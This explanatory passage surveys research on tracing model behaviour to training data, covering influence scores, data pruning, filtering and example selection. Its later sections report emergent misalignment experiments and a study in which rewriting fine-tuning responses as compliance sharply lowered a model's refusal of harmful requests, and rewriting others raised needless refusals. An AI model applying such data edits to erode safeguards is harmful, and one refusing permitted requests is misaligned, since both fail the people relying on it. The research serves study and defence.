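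Part of the explanation may be that the model has already learned many of the facts. In training, a token pushes up its own score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to it. If the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 95% in one passage and 10% in another, the push is 0.05 in the first and 0.9 in the second, which is 18 times as strong. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar effect for very common facts, which the model learns early in training. But the model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

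Many influential passages support a good guess rather than state the answer. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different person called Alemayehu, whose name may have helped the model guess Addis Ababa. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Of TrackStar's passages, 62% contained at least part of the correct answer. Some results were noise, such as a podcast about comics for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

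Keyword search is better for an editor who needs a source to cite, because it finds text that states the claim. A developer who wants to know why a model gives a wrong answer needs the text that affects the answer, which may not mention the claim at all. However, as in the LoRIF experiments, one extra training step on a passage shows how it changes the finished model, but not whether the model originally learned the fact from it.

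### Checking the scores by removing text

The studies so far judged passages by reading them or by training the finished model a little more. In *Under the Influence*, Johannes Sindlinger and three colleagues used retraining to establish which text mattered. They removed the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the queries that the original model got right and the second model got wrong, then checked whether influence scores for the original model picked out the removed sentences.

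The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. The team ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels the effect of whatever the two share. The table shows how many of the top ten training sentences contained the pattern or fact, for the best of three methods and the models with the most training data.

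| Pattern or fact | Correct | Incorrect | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 30% |
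| Facts, mixed public-domain text | The true answer | Another answer | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The true answer | Another answer | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences in each test pair differ only in the pronoun, so the search only had to look for sentences with that word.

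Most of the other sentences in the top ten had some connection to the query. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help the model match a pronoun to a boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date, were also common. Sindlinger's team attribute this to scaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

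The figures for facts are strict. For less common names, the team had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two things, but counted them as misses when they appeared in the top ten. The model may have needed some of those sentences.

The results for facts also rest on fewer queries than the full benchmark contains. Removing the text lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points on the facts that the data covered. Just 52 facts in the mixed text and 261 in Wikipedia qualified, meaning that the full model knew them and the second model did not. The team trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs could have decided whether some of these facts qualified.

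Ranking by difference also can't be used in many real cases, because it requires knowing the right answer and a suitable wrong one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts, "there" sentences and question word order, but it was not enough for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negative.

### Indirect evidence for grammar

Removing every sentence with a grammatical pattern shows that those sentences matter as a group, but not whether related sentences with high influence scores matter too. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do for 15 patterns. They trained five models with 67 million parameters, each from different random starting parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every training sentence with EK-FAC.

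For each pattern, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contained it, which they call direct evidence. They took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the data, as indirect evidence. Then they removed these sentences and retrained the model from the same starting parameters, with the remaining data in the same order. As a control, they did the same with 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency.

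Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra drop was between 3.2 and 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by keyword search. The team calculated the scores on one set of test sentences and measured accuracy on another, so the result doesn't come from reusing test items.

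The effect was specific to the pattern. Removing the indirect evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the indirect evidence for another pattern lowered it by 0.3, so the scores probably didn't just pick out sentences that are useful for English in general.

The influential sentences often had part of the pattern's structure. One test pair requires the model to choose "themselves" over "itself" after a subject that contains a relative clause. The indirect evidence included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun and a matching subject but no relative clause. For the 11 patterns where the team could make the comparison, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions in the rules 1.3 to 62 times as often as the random sentences did, with a median of 4.7.

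Direct evidence made up a median of only 5.7% of a pattern's 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than 34.1%. Sindlinger's team found a much higher share, 86%, for one pattern, but their figure covers only the top ten. The share was also limited for ten of the 15 patterns because they had fewer than 60,000 direct examples in the whole dataset. A pattern with 3,000 examples could fill at most 5% of the list.

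For the five patterns with enough direct evidence, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. However, Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence, so removing the most influential direct examples would have been a fairer comparison.

The largest drops were mostly for patterns the models had barely learned, where a small disturbance could reverse many close decisions. An exception was a pattern involving the word "only", for which the models got 82% of the test pairs right, yet the extra drop was 42 points. A model can therefore do well on a test even when the ability being tested depends on a fairly small part of the data.

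This is some of the strongest evidence that influence scores find text that matters in training, because it compares repeated retraining runs with matched controls. But it tests groups of 60,000 sentences in a small model, and it does not show that any one of those sentences had an effect or that the scores predict the size of the drop.

### From small models to large ones

Dai's team trained 270 models for their test. Training that many models of the size people use would be too expensive. The team expects the method to remain valid at larger scale, citing *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), in which Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry found that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways.

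That finding is compatible with Grosse and colleagues' finding that the top passages differed between small and large models, because two rankings of ten million passages can be strongly correlated overall and still have completely different top tens. The results of Ruis and colleagues also show some overlap at the top. They identified 20 passages that explained how to calculate a slope. Eighteen of these were in the top 100 for the smaller model and eight were in the top 100 for the larger one, so at least six were in both.

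How the most influential passages change with scale depends on the task. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that influential passages stated the fact in question more often as models grew and trained for longer. Sindlinger's team found the opposite for reflexive pronouns. Models trained on more text relied less on sentences containing the pattern itself and drew on a wider range of related sentences.

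Researchers who study only small models can also miss effects that appear in larger ones. Grosse's team identified the English passages that most influenced two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the model with 810 million parameters, the passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size and was clearly visible at 52 billion parameters.

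## Choosing, removing and rewriting training examples

Learning curves describe how a model's loss changes as a developer adds examples at random. A developer who knows which examples matter could keep only those, and might reach a low loss with far less data than the curve predicts. The developer might also be able to change the model's behaviour by deleting or editing a few of them.

### Keeping the most informative examples

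Suppose a model has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". After 1,000 randomly placed examples, the gap between the nearest examples on either side of the change is about 0.002 on average. The model would find the same gap without the other 998 examples. Only about one new random example in 500 would fall inside the gap and narrow it. If the developer could place each example in the middle of the remaining gap, nine examples would narrow it to about 0.002.

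Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, calculated how much choosing training examples can reduce the error of a perceptron, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and checks whether the sum is positive. They call an example hard if it lies close to the true boundary between the classes. With n random examples, the error falls as 1/n. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, and keeps a smaller fraction of the original dataset as it grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

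The theory attaches three conditions to this result.

- **The fraction kept has to shrink.** A developer who always keeps the hardest half, for example, does better at first but ends up with the same power law as before.
- **Data has to be plentiful.** With little data, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random, and keeping the easiest is better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and the model needs to know that before it can use the fine detail in the hard ones.
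- **The score has to be accurate.** In practice, a roughly trained model has to estimate which examples are hard. If its boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, it mislabels about 6% of items, and with a very large dataset there is no further gain from keeping less than 24% of the data. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

The exponential curve is also based only on the number of examples kept. In the line example, a developer choosing from randomly placed points would need about 1,000 candidates to find nine in the right places. Good selection therefore saves training time, and labelling costs if the score doesn't need labels, but the developer still has to collect all the candidates.

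Sorscher's team confirmed the main predictions on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, keeping hard images helped when the original dataset was large and hurt when it was small. A network pretrained on a large image collection did as well after fine-tuning on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it.

The gains on ImageNet were much smaller. Most of the scores that had worked on small datasets did poorly, and even with the best, the team could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. One of the best was Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, which takes thousands of training runs to compute. The team found a score that needs less computation and did about as well until only 70–80% of the images remained. It groups images by the features a pre-trained network extracts from them and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard.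 ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative images, so an unfiltered collection might allow more pruning.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods of this kind are generally unsuitable when the developer keeps about 30% of the data or less. The theory predicts the largest gains in that range, so the paper concludes that these methods can't beat the power law. One likely reason is that the hardest examples resemble each other. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) notes that choosing by difficulty often picks redundant examples from a limited part of the data.

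### The best filter depends on compute

Developers of language models usually filter web text for quality before training. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size.

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of web text, a filter keeps the best 10 billion, and a fresh token from the filtered set is worth three from the unfiltered pool. The table gives the value of each choice in fresh unfiltered tokens, calculated with the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues.

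| Training tokens | Filtered set: epochs | Filtered set: value | Whole pool: epochs | Whole pool: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 30 billion | 0.1 | 10 billion |
| 40 billion | 4 | 112 billion | 0.4 | 40 billion |
| 160 billion | 16 | 317 billion | 1.6 | 159 billion |
| 640 billion | 64 | 484 billion | 6.4 | 556 billion |

Training on the filtered set is clearly better for a short run, but training on the whole pool becomes better after about 530 billion training tokens, or 53 passes over the filtered text.

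*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that filtering helped models that match images with captions in short training runs but not in long ones. The study started with 128 million image–caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps about 10%. When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data gave accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher than the unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million pairs, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

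They also ranked the pairs by quality and divided them into tenths. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth was less useful than fresh pairs from the third-best tenth. They used measurements on the separate tenths to predict that keeping the top 10% would work best for training runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. Tests on the combined sets agreed well with the predicted curves. These thresholds may not hold for larger collections, because the models learn by comparing pairs with each other, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

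*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether a language model's training data needs filtering when there is enough compute. The researchers took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes for different numbers of steps and measured the loss on three other collections of text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up.

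Adding scrambled text to the training data can even improve a large model. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within additional web pages and added these pages to the training text. A small model did worse with the shuffled pages, but a model with 330 million parameters did better with them after about 11 billion training tokens, except when they outnumbered the normal pages eight to one. Shuffling a page that contains "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" on the same page, so a large enough model can learn something from the words. A small model has to use some of its limited capacity on the shuffled text.

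The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the collection. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over unfiltered text to overtake the result from a standard filter when the collection had 670 million tokens, but about ten passes when it had 10 billion. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri's team projected that unfiltered text would win at about 10^30 operations, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs. The exact figure is very uncertain because the projection extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested, but it still supports filtering for a developer with today's compute.

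The result also depends on what the discarded text contains. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size will learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Pages supporting the right answer were more than ten times as common as pages contradicting it. Common Crawl may have more errors in subjects where misinformation is widespread.

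### Choosing examples by influence score

A general quality filter ranks text the same way for every purpose. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used gradients to choose examples for a particular task. They studied instruction tuning, in which a developer fine-tunes a language model on instructions paired with good responses. They had about 270,000 such pairs to choose from and a handful of examples of each target task.

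1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pairs for four epochs, and save a version after each epoch.
2. For each saved version, compute the gradient of every pair, rescale it as the Adam optimiser would, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the gradients of the target examples, and measure how closely each pair's gradient points in the same direction.
4. Train the final model on the 5% of pairs with the highest scores.

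The score for a pair z and a query q adds up the results from the saved versions θₖ:

score = Σₖ ηₖ cos(∇L(q, θₖ), u(z, θₖ))

Here ηₖ is the learning rate and u is the rescaled gradient. The formula uses the cosine to ignore the gradients' lengths, because short responses tend to have longer gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. It omits curvature, so it is closer to TracIn than to an influence function.

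Training on the selected 5% often gave better results than training on all the pairs. Less data can be better because a mixture of unrelated instructions can make a specific skill harder to learn. Pairs chosen with a small model also worked for larger models and models from other families, which reduces the compute needed for scoring.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this success comes from the gradients. It compared LESS gradients with two simpler ways of measuring similarity, one based on the model's internal activations and the other on embeddings from a small separate model. The researchers used the same selection rule for all three, selected 500 to 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on them.

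LESS gave the lowest loss on the target examples for all five tasks and at every selection size. The activation and embedding methods sometimes did worse than random choice. LESS was clearly the most accurate on three of the five tasks. The activation method was the most accurate on school mathematics, and random choice was competitive on programming when the selection was large. The advantage over random choice generally shrank as the number of examples grew. With a different collection of candidates, the two simpler methods matched or beat LESS on accuracy. A lower loss on the target examples therefore does not guarantee better performance on the task.

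These comparisons give each method the same number of training examples, but not the same compute. LESS computes a gradient for every candidate example at each of four saved versions of the model, which takes about as much compute as training on the full collection for four epochs. A developer who needs a model for only one task could use that compute for training instead. LESS is easier to justify if the developer can reuse the stored gradients for many tasks, or if the selected data produces a better model than the full collection would with any amount of compute.

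Some newer methods change what the score measures. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025), for example, scores examples by their influence on whether a model's answers are correct, which could narrow the gap between loss and performance that Nayak's team found.

### Why the top scorers can be near-copies

An influence score does not depend on which other examples the developer has already chosen. Two copies of an example have the same gradient and therefore the same score, so if one ranks near the top, the other does too, even though the second copy adds little.

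Choosing the examples with the highest scores can select duplicates, which a penalty for similarity can prevent. Suppose examples a and b are copies that each score 0.9, and c is a different example that scores 0.6. A developer who takes the top two gets both copies. Now suppose the similarity is 1 between a and b and 0.2 between a and c, and the developer subtracts half the similarity from each pair's total score. The pair a and b scores 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, and the pair a and c scores 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, so the developer takes a and c. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines influence scores with a penalty of this general kind, measuring similarity between compressed gradients.

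Taking the top scorers can also leave part of the task poorly covered. LESS gives each candidate its highest score on any part of the target task, so candidates that suit one part very well can fill the whole selection. In the tests by Nayak and colleagues, a similar rule of taking the top scorers did consistently worse than other rules on three of the five tasks. Going through the target examples in turn and taking the closest remaining candidate to each tended to work best for small selections. For larger ones, the better rules included one that gives less weight to candidates with many near-duplicates. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) also chooses examples step by step, to avoid favouring some abilities over others.

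### Scoring data against a concept

Developers often want to trace a general tendency, such as flattery or malice, to training examples, but an influence function scores examples against a specific query. The highest-scoring examples may therefore share the query's wording rather than the tendency. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model.

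A concept here is a direction v in the activations of one layer. Researchers can find it by comparing the model's activations when it behaves maliciously with those when it behaves normally. The concept's strength on a query is c(q) = v · a(q), where a(q) stands for the layer's activations. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means the training example strengthens the concept, the formula is

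score = −∇c(q)·(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z)

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss.

Leaving out the curvature and the links between activations and parameters gives two much simpler scores. The first, projection difference, measures the difference along v between the activations on the training response and those on the response the model would have given by itself. The second, vector filter, only measures how strongly the training example activates v. Neither needs parameter gradients. Kowal's team timed all the methods on 1,000 examples, excluding the time spent preparing the curvature matrix.

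| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1.0 |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 |

The team tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. They built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and mathematics with mistakes. They fine-tuned a model on each, removed the examples that most supported malice, and retrained.

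Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced malicious answers in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring examples increased malicious answers. With insecure code, the malice score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on only those examples.

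The fast methods worked well for opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions in the malice test. They were much less reliable when the training data looked different from the test, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples in the mathematics data. Wrong calculations don't necessarily activate a direction for malice, even if training on many of them makes a model more malicious. Gradients can detect this indirect effect, which activations alone may miss.

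The vector filter did best in a more realistic test, on a public collection of conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. Some of the difference in malice may come from training on less data, since malice rose with the amount of data in this test.

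### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Deleting influential examples worked when half of a narrow dataset was bad. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried deletion on a broad fine-tuning dataset and compared it with other ways of using the same influence scores. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples that most supported abstention and the 1,600 that most opposed it. They then retrained from the same starting model, with the examples in the same order, after making one of four changes to a chosen group:

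- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight in the loss
- replacing their responses with polite statements that the question can't be answered
- replacing their responses with statements of willingness to answer

For comparison, they made the same changes to random groups of 1,600. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after training on the abstaining responses.

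| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Supporting examples rewritten | Opposing examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples raised abstention by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with 0 to 5.5 for rewriting random ones. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. After the opposing examples were rewritten, 68% of the largest model's refusals were justified, down from 77%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

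Deletion and upweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, although these are the changes that influence functions are meant to predict. Abstention sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Neither changing the weights more strongly nor changing more examples helped. The effect of rewriting, however, generally grew as the team increased the number of rewritten examples from 800 to 3,200.

The effects of rewriting also changed during training. Rewriting the supporting examples often produced a large early rise in abstention that then faded. Rewriting the opposing examples tended to take effect more slowly, and the effect was still growing late in training. Gemma was an exception, because rewriting the supporting examples had the larger final effect. A test at a single point in training could therefore be misleading about which group matters more.

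Rewriting probably works better than deletion because it teaches the model something new, whereas deletion leaves many similar examples in place. If thousands of other examples also teach a model when to abstain, removing 1,600 may change little. This would also explain why deletion worked for Kowal's team, whose datasets had one concentrated source of bad behaviour. Removing a whole subject can have a lasting effect. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without text on dangerous biology remained noticeably worse at the subject after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

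The influence scores still mattered, because rewriting random examples had much less effect. Many of the opposing examples gave a confident answer to a question that called for an abstention, so replacing the answer corrected what the example taught. In tests on the smallest model, choosing examples to rewrite by influence score worked better than choosing them by gradient similarity, TRAK or loss. Scores computed with that model also worked for the three larger models, though the size of the effect varied.

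Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the largest model, this time studying its refusal of harmful requests. The table gives the model's safety scores on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. With the original data, the model scored 84.1 out of 100.

| Change | Supporting examples | Opposing examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses replaced with refusals | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
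| Responses replaced with compliance | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Weight doubled | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Deleted | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |

Doubling the weight of the supporting examples should have made the model safer, but its score fell. Doubling the weight of the opposing examples raised it. Both changes were small enough that chance could explain them. Rewriting examples to teach compliance had a large effect even when the examples were chosen at random. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score from 79.2 to 34.6, and rewriting the supporting examples lowered it to 33.4. Much of the effect therefore came from the new responses rather than from the choice of examples. Rewriting the supporting examples as refusals made the model refuse needlessly more often, lowering its score on a test of such refusals from 51.6 to 25.2 (higher is better).

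### Paying data suppliers

Influence scores for single examples are too unstable for a developer to use them to divide revenue among the people who supplied the data. Luo's team ranked the same 64,000 examples with two models from the same family, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Only 41.5% of the 1,600 most supportive examples were the same for both. Chance alone would give 2.5%, so the rankings do contain real information. But if a developer paid only for the top 1,600, switching from one model to the other would change more than half of the examples paid for.

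The choice of method would also change the payments. On three of the four datasets that Kowal and colleagues used, scores from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods use gradients and curvature and differ mainly in whether they measure influence on an answer or on a concept. Payments would also depend on which queries or concepts were chosen. A supplier of medical text would earn more if most of the queries were about medicine. The amount of compute matters too because, as in filtering, a page that lowers the quality of a small model may improve a large one.

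Payments for whole collections have a firmer basis, because retraining can measure their effects more reliably. With five suppliers, there are only 31 possible combinations of their collections. A developer could train a small model several times on each combination, average the results to reduce noise, and calculate each supplier's Shapley value directly. The result would still depend on the tests used and on how well the small model represents the large one. Influence scores could help the developer decide which collections are worth testing this way, or find mislabelled examples before paying for them.

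Retraining also can't determine which rule should be used to value a supplier's data. If two suppliers sell the same news archive, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, while the Shapley value divides the archive's value between them. The developer and the suppliers would have to agree which rule to use.
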